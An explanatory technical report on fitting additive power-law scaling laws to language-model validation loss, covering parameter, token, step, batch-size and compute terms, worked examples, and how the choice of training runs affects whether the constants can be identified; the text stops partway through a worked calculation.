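# Fitting additive power-law scaling laws to validation loss and testing how far they extrapolate

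## Background: validation loss, power laws and the quantities that are scaled

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. For language models, the usual measure of performance is validation loss, and the resources are the size of the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation used in training. An additive scaling law expresses the loss as a constant plus one term for each resource, with each term shrinking as its resource grows. Researchers fit these laws to small training runs and use them to estimate the loss of larger or longer ones.

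### What validation loss measures

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a probability of 1/20 gives 3.0, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's loss, L, is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent and describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits.

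Validation loss is measured on text that was not used in training, because a model can memorise its training text and its loss there may be misleadingly low. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, scored all the models in a comparison on a single validation set that did not overlap any training set and was large enough to keep the noise low. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. Training loss is a reasonable substitute when every batch is new text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used smoothed training loss because their corpus held more tokens than any run consumed, so no text was repeated.

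Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, tokenized in the same way, because a different vocabulary rescales the loss. Small differences in loss also matter. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity (equivalent to cross-entropy) of about 0.99 on its current main evaluation set and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A 2% forecast error would be roughly a quarter of the gap between those two models.

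### Why laboratories want to know the loss in advance

Hoffmann and colleagues note that a laboratory can typically afford to train its largest model only once. It therefore can't try ten learning rates at full size and keep the best. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes the usual solution, which is to find good settings on smaller runs and extrapolate. Even the smaller runs have become expensive. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments now make up most of the cost of developing a model. In the best-known successful extrapolation, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on held-out code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

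Validation loss is useful because it tracks the capabilities people want and changes more smoothly than they do. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots benchmark performance against validation loss for models trained in different ways, and the points fall on a single curve. Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar finding, that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their losses are equal. Predicting task performance directly from scale is much harder. In an earlier study that they cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. The loss also leaves out a large part of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

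### Parameters, steps, tokens and compute

Five quantities recur in everything that follows.

The parameter count N is the number of trained weights in the model. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. This changes N substantially for small models. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a model 768 numbers wide, the embedding table holds 39 million parameters, which is about 39% of a 100-million-parameter model but a negligible share of a 70-billion-parameter one.

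Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, updates them once. S is the number of steps so far and b is the batch size in tokens, so the number of training tokens processed is

D = b × S.

Authors use D for either the number of tokens processed in training, b × S, or the number of tokens in the dataset. The two are equal in a single pass over fresh text, but when the data repeats, b × S counts the same text more than once. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, D usually means the size of the dataset. Their standard run took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens in total, which is nearly six passes through their training text.

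Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For a dense transformer, the standard architecture in which every weight takes part in processing every token,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Making a prediction uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N operations per token. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many, another 4N. The formula leaves out the attention operations that grow with context length. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect these because their models were wide compared with a twelfth of their 1,024-token context. Li and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail for contexts of 128,000 tokens or more.

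Take a model of 100 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 500,000 tokens:

- D = 500,000 × 10,000 = 5 billion tokens
- D/N = 5 billion / 100 million = 50 tokens per parameter
- C ≈ 6 × 10^8 × 5×10^9 = 3×10^18 FLOPs

A machine that sustained 10^15 operations a second would finish the small run in 50 minutes. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter and takes about 5.9×10^23 FLOPs. The small run uses more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla but only about a 200,000th of the compute, so a run can be large by one measure and small by the other. Any two of N, D and C determine the third.

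### Power laws, exponents and the floor

In a pure power law, multiplying a resource by some factor always multiplies the loss by a corresponding factor, however much of the resource there already was. With a floor added, and N as the only resource that varies, the law is

L = E + A/N^α.

Here E is the floor, which the loss approaches as N grows without limit. The power term is A/N^α, where α is the exponent and A sets the term's size. The reducible loss, L − E, is the part that more parameters can still remove.

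Suppose α is 0.3. Doubling N multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.3 = 0.81, a cut of 19%. Increasing N tenfold multiplies it by 10^−0.3 = 0.50, and cutting the reducible loss to a tenth would take about 2,150 times as many parameters. In a law with several power terms, the same increase in one resource cuts the reducible loss by a smaller fraction, because it shrinks only that resource's term.

Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, which is a straight line with slope −α. This works only after subtracting the floor. The logarithm of L itself is the logarithm of a sum, and it bends. An invented example shows by how much, with a floor of 2.00, an exponent of 0.3 and a reducible loss of 1.00 at ten million parameters:

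| Parameters | Reducible loss | Loss | Slope of log L since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 1.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 10^8 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −0.079 |
| 10^9 | 0.25 | 2.25 | −0.046 |
| 10^10 | 0.13 | 2.13 | −0.025 |

The reducible loss keeps a slope of −0.3 throughout, while the slope of the total loss starts at about a quarter of that and gets shallower. A straight line through the first two losses, extended to ten billion parameters, gives a loss of 1.74, which is impossible because it is below the floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that leaving out the floor can easily produce an exponent less than half the correct value. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the fit included a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, so their exponent of 0.076 for N describes the total loss, which is multiplied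 by 0.95 when the number of parameters doubles. They saw no flattening within their range, though they knew the loss had to flatten eventually.

Loss cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways, and even a perfect model can only give each continuation its true probability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) decomposes expected cross-entropy exactly into the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, and the model's own error. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise interpret their fitted E as the entropy of natural text.

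That reading needs some caution, because the fitted constant is just the value that best matches the measured points. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits scaling laws to networks that re-encode the internal activity of another network. A large enough sparse autoencoder can reproduce its input perfectly, so the researchers expected the constant to be zero. Leaving it out made the fit substantially worse, and they could offer only a hypothesis as to why. The constant can also depend on whatever the experimenter held fixed. When Hestness and colleagues trained translation models of fixed size on more and more data, the error levelled off at a value set by the model's limited capacity, and a larger model would have reached a lower error.

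The power law also fails when the dataset is too small. Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions: one where the model has too little data to do better than guess, one where the power law holds, and one where the floor dominates. Their 1,000-class image classifiers did no better than chance until they had about 25 images per class. Points from the first region are almost useless for estimating the slope of the power law.

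### Fitting, testing and extrapolating

Fitting a law means choosing its constants so that the formula comes close to measured losses. Testing it means comparing its predictions with losses that were not used in the fit. A good fit alone is weak evidence, because a formula with five adjustable constants can match a few dozen points quite closely and still be wrong elsewhere. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters had a typical error in the logarithm of the loss of 0.048 on the points used to fit it and 0.079 on held-out models of 60 to 600 million parameters.

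Predicting held-out points that lie among the fitted ones is interpolation, and any smooth curve that fits the neighbouring points will do reasonably well. Predicting points beyond the fitted range is extrapolation, which is harder because its accuracy depends on the shape of the formula. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested both. It first split the model and data sizes into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine, with an average error under 1% and a standard deviation under 5%. It then fitted only the small configurations and predicted all the larger ones. In the ImageNet image-classification test, the fitted configurations had at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data, and the average error was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. A similar test on WikiText-103,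 a collection of Wikipedia text, gave an average error of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations are a better guide to the error of a single prediction.

With language models, one can extrapolate to later checkpoints (saved states) of a model already in training or to models larger than any in the fit. Accuracy on later checkpoints is only weak evidence of accuracy on larger models. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, reports predictions within 1% at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. Li and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how far a scaling law can extrapolate.

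### A short history

Power laws in data size are older than large language models, but Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed how widely they hold. Using about 50 years of GPU time, they found power-law learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better architectures shifted the curves down without making them steeper. Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but they measured 0.06 to 0.09 for language. They varied the amount of data and picked the best model size for each amount. Two years later, Rosenfeld and colleagues combined data and model size in one formula, which adds a power term for each to a constant. It was the first joint additive law of the kind this report covers. They wrapped it in a further function to cover the region of random guessing, and described it as a good approximation rather than the true underlying dependency.

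Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, studied scaling in transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and one of their fits was a sum of a term in N and a term in training steps. For a tenfold larger compute budget, they recommended making the model 5.5 times bigger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens, and much of the field followed this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. One of their three analyses was an additive fit in N and D with a floor. They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it did better across a large range of tasks. Both groups had fitted smooth, convincing curves, and later work reviewed by Li and colleagues traced most of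 their disagreement to choices such as how long the learning rate warmed up, how it decayed and which parameters counted towards N.

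## Choosing which power terms to add

Every term in an additive law costs two fitted constants, a coefficient and an exponent, and the floor costs one more. The choice of terms also limits what a fit can reveal. Without a batch-size term, for instance, two runs of the same model on the same number of tokens get the same predicted loss even if one used batches fifty times larger. These are the main candidates, in one notation:

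| Resources | Predicted loss L | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|
| N | E + A/N^α | 3 |
| N and D | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |
| N and S, no floor | (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S | 4, plus 2 to convert S into S_min |
| N, b and S | E + A/N^α + B/b^β + H/S^γ | 7 |
| N, S and C | E + A/N^α + B/S^β + G/C^γ | 7 |

The letters are local to each row, so the B in one law has nothing to do with the B in another.

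### One resource and a floor

The three-constant form suits experiments in which only one thing changes. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) applies it to models of gene activity. The runs in its main comparison differed only in parameter count, and all used 200,000 cells and 60,000 steps. The fitted floor therefore includes any error due to the fixed data and training length.

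Compute can also be the single resource, but C alone does not determine the loss, because the same budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Researchers therefore keep only the best run at each budget. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboJEPA* for models that predict how a scene will change as a robot moves. Their loss is the distance between predicted and actual image features, not a cross-entropy. They fitted the law to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tested it on models with 4 and 8 billion. A floor plus a single power of C missed the held-out losses by 0.0020 on real-robot recordings and 0.0037 on simulated kitchens. Adding a constant that let the exponent vary with the logarithm of C cut the errors to 0.0006 and 0.0014. It also moved the fitted floor for the simulated kitchens from 0.075 to 0.171 on the same data, so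 a fitted floor depends on the formula as well as on the thing measured.

### Parameters and tokens

The five-constant law in N and D is the Chinchilla form, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Li and colleagues describe validation loss as the sum of three errors: one that would remain with unlimited resources, one from having too few parameters and one from having too little data. Because the terms are added, increasing the number of parameters lowers the predicted loss by the same amount however much data the model sees.

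Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained in 2024, when they refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' runs with a more precise procedure:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model of 100 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens:

- parameter term: 482.01 / 605.9 ≈ 0.80
- data term: 2085.43 / 3,531 ≈ 0.59
- predicted loss: 1.82 + 0.80 + 0.59 ≈ 3.20, after rounding

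Doubling N would lower the loss by 0.17 and doubling D would lower it by 0.13. Doubling both would lower it by 0.30, exactly the sum of the two.

The law also gives the best way to spend a compute budget. Hold C fixed, so that D = C/(6N), and look for the N with the lowest loss. A larger model shrinks the parameter term but leaves fewer tokens, which increases the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the point where the two effects balance:

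αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving for N gives

N* = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). With the refitted constants these exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so with ten times the compute, the best model has about 3.3 times the parameters and is trained on about 3.1 times the tokens.

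For the example run's budget of 3×10^18 FLOPs, the formula's optimum is 141 million parameters and 3.5 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter, with a predicted loss of 3.19. The actual run used 50 tokens per parameter, and its loss is only 0.01 higher. Because loss changes very little near the optimum, a law can predict loss accurately and still be far off on the optimal parameter and token counts.

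At the best split, both power terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the reducible loss is also a power law in compute, here with an exponent of 0.18. The two-resource law therefore already implies a smooth curve of loss against compute, and such a curve is not evidence for a separate compute term. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) fits separate laws for compute, data and parameters around a shared floor. Adding them together would count much of the same improvement twice.

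Two related forms are easy to confuse with this one. The law in N and D from Kaplan and colleagues raises a sum of two terms to a power, so the two resources interact. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts four constants in that law and notes that its exponents for N and D cannot be fitted independently. Muennighoff and colleagues' form for repeated data replaces N and D with effective quantities that level off as the model gets too large for its data or the text repeats. The same paper counts seven constants in this form. If no text repeats, the form is identical to the Chinchilla one, as Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*.

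### Replacing tokens with steps

If every run uses the same batch size, steps can replace tokens without changing the law. Since D = bS, the data term becomes (B/b^β)/S^β. With b = 500,000, the refitted coefficient is 2085.43/121.5, so

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 17.2/S^0.3658.

At 10,000 steps the last term is 0.59, as before. The coefficient 17.2 applies only to this batch size; at a million tokens per batch it would be 13.3. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the losses of finished runs, so the substitution alone does not make their formula describe the loss partway through a run.

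Kaplan and colleagues did fit whole learning curves, using every step after warm-up. Their law in model size and steps is

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S,

with α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5×10^13 and S_c = 2,100. S_min is not the number of steps the model actually took. It is the number that would have reached the same loss with an extremely large batch.

The conversion rests on a trade-off between steps and tokens. Very large batches reach a given loss in the fewest steps, S_min, and very small ones reach it with the fewest tokens, D_min. In between, Kaplan and colleagues used the relation

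(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1.

They defined the critical batch size, b_crit, as D_min/S_min. Substituting D = bS and solving gives

S_min = S / (1 + b_crit/b).

A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2024) derives this by approximating how much one update changes the loss. Each update uses a gradient estimated from a batch, and larger batches give less noisy estimates. With the best learning rate for each batch size, one step on an unlimited batch lowers the loss by the same amount as 1 + b_noise/b steps on batches of size b, where b_noise measures gradient noise. The paper shows that b_noise is also the critical batch size.

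The correction is slightly awkward to use because b_crit depends on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it as 2×10^8/L^(1/0.21) tokens, which roughly doubles whenever the loss falls by 13%, so L appears on both sides of the equation. For the example run, one can guess a loss, calculate b_crit and S_min, calculate a new loss from those, and repeat until the values stop changing. This gives a critical batch of about 620,000 tokens, 4,470 effective steps out of the 10,000 taken, and a loss of 3.37. This loss can't be compared with the 3.20 above because the two laws come from different text and a different tokenizer.

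Su and colleagues found that Kaplan and colleagues' formulas still worked for models of up to 33 billion parameters, but that the constants changed considerably with the data, tokenizer and context length. They recommend estimating the constants in stages for each new setup. Seven small models trained until they stop improving are enough to estimate N_c and α_N. A model of about 10 million parameters, trained on batches of 40 million tokens, then gives S_c and α_S, because increasing the batch size further no longer changes the loss curve.

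The correction has a more basic weakness. Writing S as D/b turns it into

S_min = D / (b + b_crit).

For a fixed number of tokens, a smaller batch always gives more effective steps and so a lower predicted loss. As Schaipp points out, the predicted best batch size is therefore one, but in practice the best batch size with the standard AdamW optimizer grows with the token budget.

### Giving batch size its own term

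Schaipp's remedy is to split the data term in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/b^β + H/S^γ.

(Schaipp writes M for b, K for S and C for H.) The form resembles a theoretical bound on how fast noisy optimization converges, in which the error shrinks with the square root of the batch size and of the number of steps. Schaipp fits the exponents to the data.

With a fixed token budget, S = D/b, so a larger batch reduces the batch term and increases the step term. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

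b* = [βB/(γH)]^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ)).

N does not appear, so the best batch size depends only on the number of tokens. Put b* and the matching number of steps back into the law, and both terms become proportional to D^(−τ), with τ = βγ/(β+γ). They merge into one:

L = E + A/N^α + B̂/D^τ.

The full law reduces to the Chinchilla form when every run uses its best batch size, and it also covers runs that use other batch sizes.

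Schaipp fitted the seven constants to 246 runs from a public collection of language models with 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters, keeping the best learning rate for each combination of model size, batch size and token budget. The resulting rule for the best batch size was b* = 0.67 × D^0.566. The researchers who produced the runs had fitted b* = 0.58 × D^0.571 directly to the best batch sizes. For 5 billion tokens, both rules give just over 200,000 tokens per batch. The example run's batch of 500,000 tokens is about 2.4 times that size, which raises the loss predicted by Schaipp's law by 0.015.

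The practical attraction is that batch sizes other than the best also help to fit the law. A direct fit of b* needs a full sweep of batch sizes at each model size and token budget just to find the best one. Schaipp discarded most of each sweep at random and fitted both ways again:

| Batch sizes kept per sweep | Runs | b* from the seven-constant law | b* from a direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.67 × D^0.566 | 6.29 × D^0.468 |
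| 3 | 102 | 0.48 × D^0.580 | 8.59 × D^0.455 |
| 2 | 68 | 0.84 × D^0.555 | 2,853 × D^0.210 |
| 1 | 34 | 5.92 × D^0.475 | 3.61 × D^0.514 |

With two batch sizes per sweep, or 28% of the runs, the law recovers nearly the same rule. At 100 billion tokens it gives a batch of 1.07 million tokens, against 1.12 million from all the runs, while the direct fit gives 0.58 million. With one batch size per sweep, the law also fails. The direct fits look weak even in the table's top row because every fit in the table leaves out the largest token budget for each model size. Each run still needs its learning rate tuned, so the saving is smaller than it looks. The full collection held roughly 3,000 runs before Schaipp selected the best ones.

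The law estimates the floor, E, much less accurately. The fitted value was about 10^−11, effectively zero, which is too low to be the unpredictability of natural text. For a 100-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens at the best batch size, the three power terms come to 1.11, 0.89 and 0.68. Their exponents are so small (0.13 to 0.18) that the terms barely shrink over the range of the runs, so their sum can take the place of a constant. A mild penalty on extreme values of E raised it to 0.73 without much effect on the batch-size rule. On a second set of 191 runs, from the OpenEuroLLM project, the floor was 0.26. *Predict before you train* had a similar problem with the Chinchilla form. The floor for its task must be above zero, but the fit put it near zero, and the data were not enough to determine it.

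A wrong floor distorts the exponents, and the split between N and D depends on them. Schaipp also fitted the Chinchilla form directly to the runs with the best batch sizes and got E = 1.26, α = 0.166 and β = 0.336, which makes the best model size grow as C^0.67. Under the seven-constant law, with α = 0.132 and τ = 0.079, it grows as C^0.37. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 4.7 times larger under the first fit and 2.4 times larger under the second, although both fits come from the same collection of runs. The seven-constant law is useful for its batch-size rule, but Schaipp concludes that it is not the most reliable tool for dividing compute between N and D.

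The law also assumes that batch size and steps have the same effect on loss at every model size. When Schaipp fitted each size separately, the step exponent γ fell from 0.28 at 60 million parameters to 0.13 at 1.07 billion. The fitted floors also varied irregularly, which makes the exponents hard to compare, but the fall in γ is at least a hint that the effect of a step depends on model size.

### Adding a compute term

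The last form in the table appears to cover three resources:

L = E + A/N^α + B/S^β + G/C^γ.

No published study seems to have fitted it, but much of its behaviour follows from the definition. Since C = 6NbS,

G/C^γ = [G/(6b)^γ] × 1/(NS)^γ.

If every run uses the same batch size, the bracket is constant and the compute term depends only on the product of N and S. The term therefore adds an interaction between model size and training length rather than the effect of a third resource.

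The most similar published law to the compute-term law is a simplified version of the general law by Caballero and colleagues. Its simplest two-resource case has a floor, a separate power term for each resource, and a product term in which each resource has its own exponent. Setting those two exponents equal gives the compute-term law at fixed batch size. The separate terms describe what happens when one resource is the bottleneck. If N is fixed and S grows without limit, the product term vanishes and E + A/N^α remains, as it would without a compute term.

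*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) goes further by replacing the separate terms with a single product. Its law for search models is a floor plus A/(N^α U^β), where N is model size and U is the amount of unique training data. This fitted the measurements substantially better than the additive form, but it is hard to believe far outside the fitted range, because it implies that even a tiny model would reach the floor with enough data.

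The compute term has no direct effect on the best split. At a fixed budget C does not change, so G/C^γ adds the same amount to the loss of every candidate model. The balance condition is αA/N^α = βB/S^β, and with S = C/(6bN) it gives

N* = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) × [C/(6b)]^(β/(α+β)).

The best N still grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and its formula doesn't include G or γ, which affect only the predicted loss at that N. However, refitting the law with an extra term changes A, B, α and β, sometimes by a lot, so the recommended model size can still change.

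The interaction shows up in the mixed derivative, which measures how the effect of extra parameters changes as training gets longer. For a purely additive law in N and S it is zero. With the compute term it is

∂²L/∂N∂S = [γ²G/(6b)^γ] × N^(−γ−1) × S^(−γ−1),

which is positive whenever G is positive. Extra parameters lower the loss, so ∂L/∂N is negative, and a positive mixed derivative brings it closer to zero as S grows. In other words, a bigger model helps less when training is longer. A fit that requires G to be positive has therefore decided the direction of the interaction before seeing any data. Real losses may not go that way, and laws such as the one in *Skaling* (2026) couple model size and data differently.

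The effect may also be small. Suppose the compute term contributes 0.20 to the loss of the example run and γ is 0.2. Doubling either N or S alone reduces the term by 0.026. Doubling both reduces it by 0.048, whereas two independent effects would reduce the loss by 0.052. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, which is several times the 0.003 difference between those reductions.

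If the batch size varies between runs, N and S no longer determine C, and batch size enters the law only through the compute term. A larger batch at the same N and S then lowers the predicted loss, which is reasonable. But at a fixed compute budget and model size, the compute term is constant, while a smaller batch allows more steps and so shrinks B/S^β. The law therefore always predicts the lowest loss at the smallest possible batch, a flaw it shares with Kaplan and colleagues' correction. Schaipp's law is the better choice for runs with different batch sizes.

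### Matching the terms to the runs

Caballero and colleagues argue for including more variables, using the result from information theory that knowing an additional quantity can never increase the average uncertainty about the loss. This doesn't support adding a compute term at fixed batch size, where C contains no information beyond N and S. The result also concerns the true relationship between the variables, whereas a researcher has to estimate the constants from a limited number of runs. Li and colleagues found that scaling studies used from 4 to several hundred data points, and most used fewer than 50. Schaipp fitted seven constants to 246 data points and still did not get a believable floor.

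Someone who only needs to choose a model size may not need a loss formula. Li and colleagues often prefer to find the best N at several compute budgets and fit a power law to those points, which takes two constants and has no floor to estimate. This method doesn't predict the loss. The five-constant law in N and S is the natural starting point for predicting loss when all runs use the same batch size. If the runs vary N and S independently enough to separate the effect of a compute term from the others, the term is worth adding to test for interaction, and worth keeping if it improves predictions for runs left out of the fit.

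## Planning the runs so that the terms can be told apart

A set of runs identifies a law's constants if only one choice fits the measured losses. Often many choices fit about equally well, because a change in one constant can offset a change in another, but they give different predictions for other models. *Skaling* describes wide valleys of constants that fit almost equally well, and reports that changes in the floor are especially easy for other constants to offset. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give a synthetic example in which two laws fit the same runs almost equally well and extrapolate very differently. A better fitting routine can expose this problem but can't add information missing from the runs.

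### One model's loss curve

Take the law with a compute term, L = E + A/N^α + B/S^β + G/C^γ, and a single model trained at a fixed batch size. N never changes, so A/N^α is a constant and merges into the floor. C equals 6NbS, so the compute term is just another power of S. The curve follows

L = E′ + B/S^β + G′/S^γ,

where E′ = E + A/N^α and G′ = G/(6Nb)^γ.

The curve cannot separate E from A/N^α because N is constant along it. For the example model of 100 million parameters, the refitted Chinchilla constants give a floor of 1.82 and a parameter term of 0.80, which sum to 2.61 before rounding. A law with a floor of 2.61 and no parameter term would fit every checkpoint equally well. For a model of ten billion parameters at the same step, the law with the parameter term predicts a loss 0.64 lower, while the law without it predicts the same loss.

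At a fixed model size, the step and compute terms differ only in their exponents, which is enough to separate them in principle but rarely in practice. Suppose the exponents are 0.3 and 0.4 and each term contributes 0.30 at step 3,160. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a single term with an exponent of 0.35 stays within 0.0015 of their sum, far less than the variation of about 0.02 between random seeds. But how the loss is divided between the two terms greatly affects predictions for larger models. With 100 times the parameters, the compute term at step 3,160 would fall from 0.30 to 0.05, while the step term would stay at 0.30.

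*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses the same difficulty for several power terms in N fitted over a narrow range of model sizes. Its remedies are a wider range or fewer terms. Separating the three unknowns E, A and α takes at least three model sizes, and more checkpoints from the same training curve don't help with the parameter term.

### Runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters

Training models of several sizes is still not enough to tell the terms apart if every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. This mistake is easy to make because a fixed ratio, such as 20, is a sensible way to train a model. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a fixed ratio makes it hard to estimate a scaling law well.

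Their argument uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each run and a column for each constant. Each entry gives the change in predicted loss per unit change in that constant (up to a sign). In the Chinchilla law, the entries are N^−α in the column for A and D^−β in the column for B. If every run has D = kN, then

D^−β = k^−β × N^−α × N^(α−β).

The column for B is therefore the column for A multiplied by a fixed number and by N^(α−β). If the exponents are equal, N^(α−β) is 1 and the columns are exactly proportional, so raising A and lowering B by a matching amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α and β at about 0.34 and 0.28. With those values, the factor is N^0.06, which varies by only 18% over a fifteenfold range of model sizes, and only this variation distinguishes the two terms. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the exponents differ by 0.018 and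 the factor varies by 5% over the same range.

The usual measure of this problem is the condition number. For A and B, with the other constants held fixed, it is the variance of the worst-determined combination of the two divided by the variance of the best-determined one. A condition number of 100 means that the worst combination has ten times the standard error of the best. Kricheli and colleagues prove that, at a single ratio, this number grows as the inverse square of the exponent gap, because the part of B's column that isn't a multiple of A's column is proportional to the gap, and the variance depends on the square of that part. For their 14 model sizes and a gap of 0.06, the condition number lies between 1,000 and 10,000. In their numerical calculations, the condition number for all five constants, including the exponents and floor, grows even faster, as the inverse sixth power of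 the gap.

Runs at one ratio do identify a simpler law. Setting β = α gives

L = E + ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B/k^α.

Different values of A and B can give the same ψ. As an invented example, suppose both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20 tokens per parameter. The pairs A = 500, B = 2,000 and A = 1,000, B = 573 both give ψ = 1,201, so they predict the same loss for every model trained at that ratio. For a model with 100 million parameters, both pairs predict a reducible loss of 1.90 at 20 tokens per parameter, but at 200 the first predicts 1.29 and the second 1.73.

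The reduced law is enough to forecast a larger model's loss at the same ratio, but it applies only at that ratio. It can't be used to choose how to divide a compute budget, because every candidate split has a different ratio. It also can't support statements such as "model size accounts for 60% of the reducible loss".

### What happened with trained models

Kricheli and colleagues tested two designs by training about 1,900 small transformers, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five text collections. The narrow design trained ten model sizes at each of twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The varied design trained the same ten sizes on each of twelve amounts of text, from about 10 to 276 million tokens, giving ratios of roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four laws to the training losses from each design and used the fits to predict the same held-out runs.

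The varied design gave the lower error in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons (97.3%). Its average held-out error (root mean square) was 0.156, against 0.237 for the narrow design. The narrow design did better on the runs used for fitting, with an average R-squared of 0.985 against 0.953 for the varied design. A close fit is therefore poor evidence of a good design, because similar runs are easier to fit.

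The choice of design also changed the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute, C. On Wikipedia text, one Chinchilla fit to the narrow design gave C^0.36, and the corresponding fit to the varied design gave C^0.68. The second figure may also be wrong, because that fit had a floor of zero.

The figure of 97.3% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparisons repeat each fit with 30 different random seeds for the optimizer, but each combination of size and data was trained only once. The comparisons cover 50 combinations of text collection, law and number of passes through the data, and the varied design won 49 of them. It also covered a far wider range of ratios, which may explain its advantage better than the grid does. When the two designs had equal numbers of runs and the grid stayed within comparable bounds, the varied design's win rate for the Chinchilla law averaged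 68.5%, and it was close to 50% on two of the five collections. In a similar comparison on ten public collections of runs, varied designs won half the time, but the rival designs in that comparison contained more than one ratio.

There is a strong algebraic argument against using a single ratio, but much weaker evidence that a full grid works better than a few well-separated ratios.

### Choosing the ratios

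Kricheli and colleagues offer a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. Compute x = k^−β for each ratio, and then

- the spread, V = mean of x² − (mean of x)²
- the threshold, τ = (1 + mean of x²)² / target condition number

If V is at least τ, the condition number for A and B meets the target, to a first approximation. With β = 0.28 and a target of 100, the ratios 20 and 200 give x = 0.432 and 0.227:

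- V = (0.432 − 0.227)² / 4 = 0.0105
- mean of x² = (0.187 + 0.051) / 2 = 0.119
- τ = 1.119² / 100 = 0.0125
- margin = V/τ = 0.84

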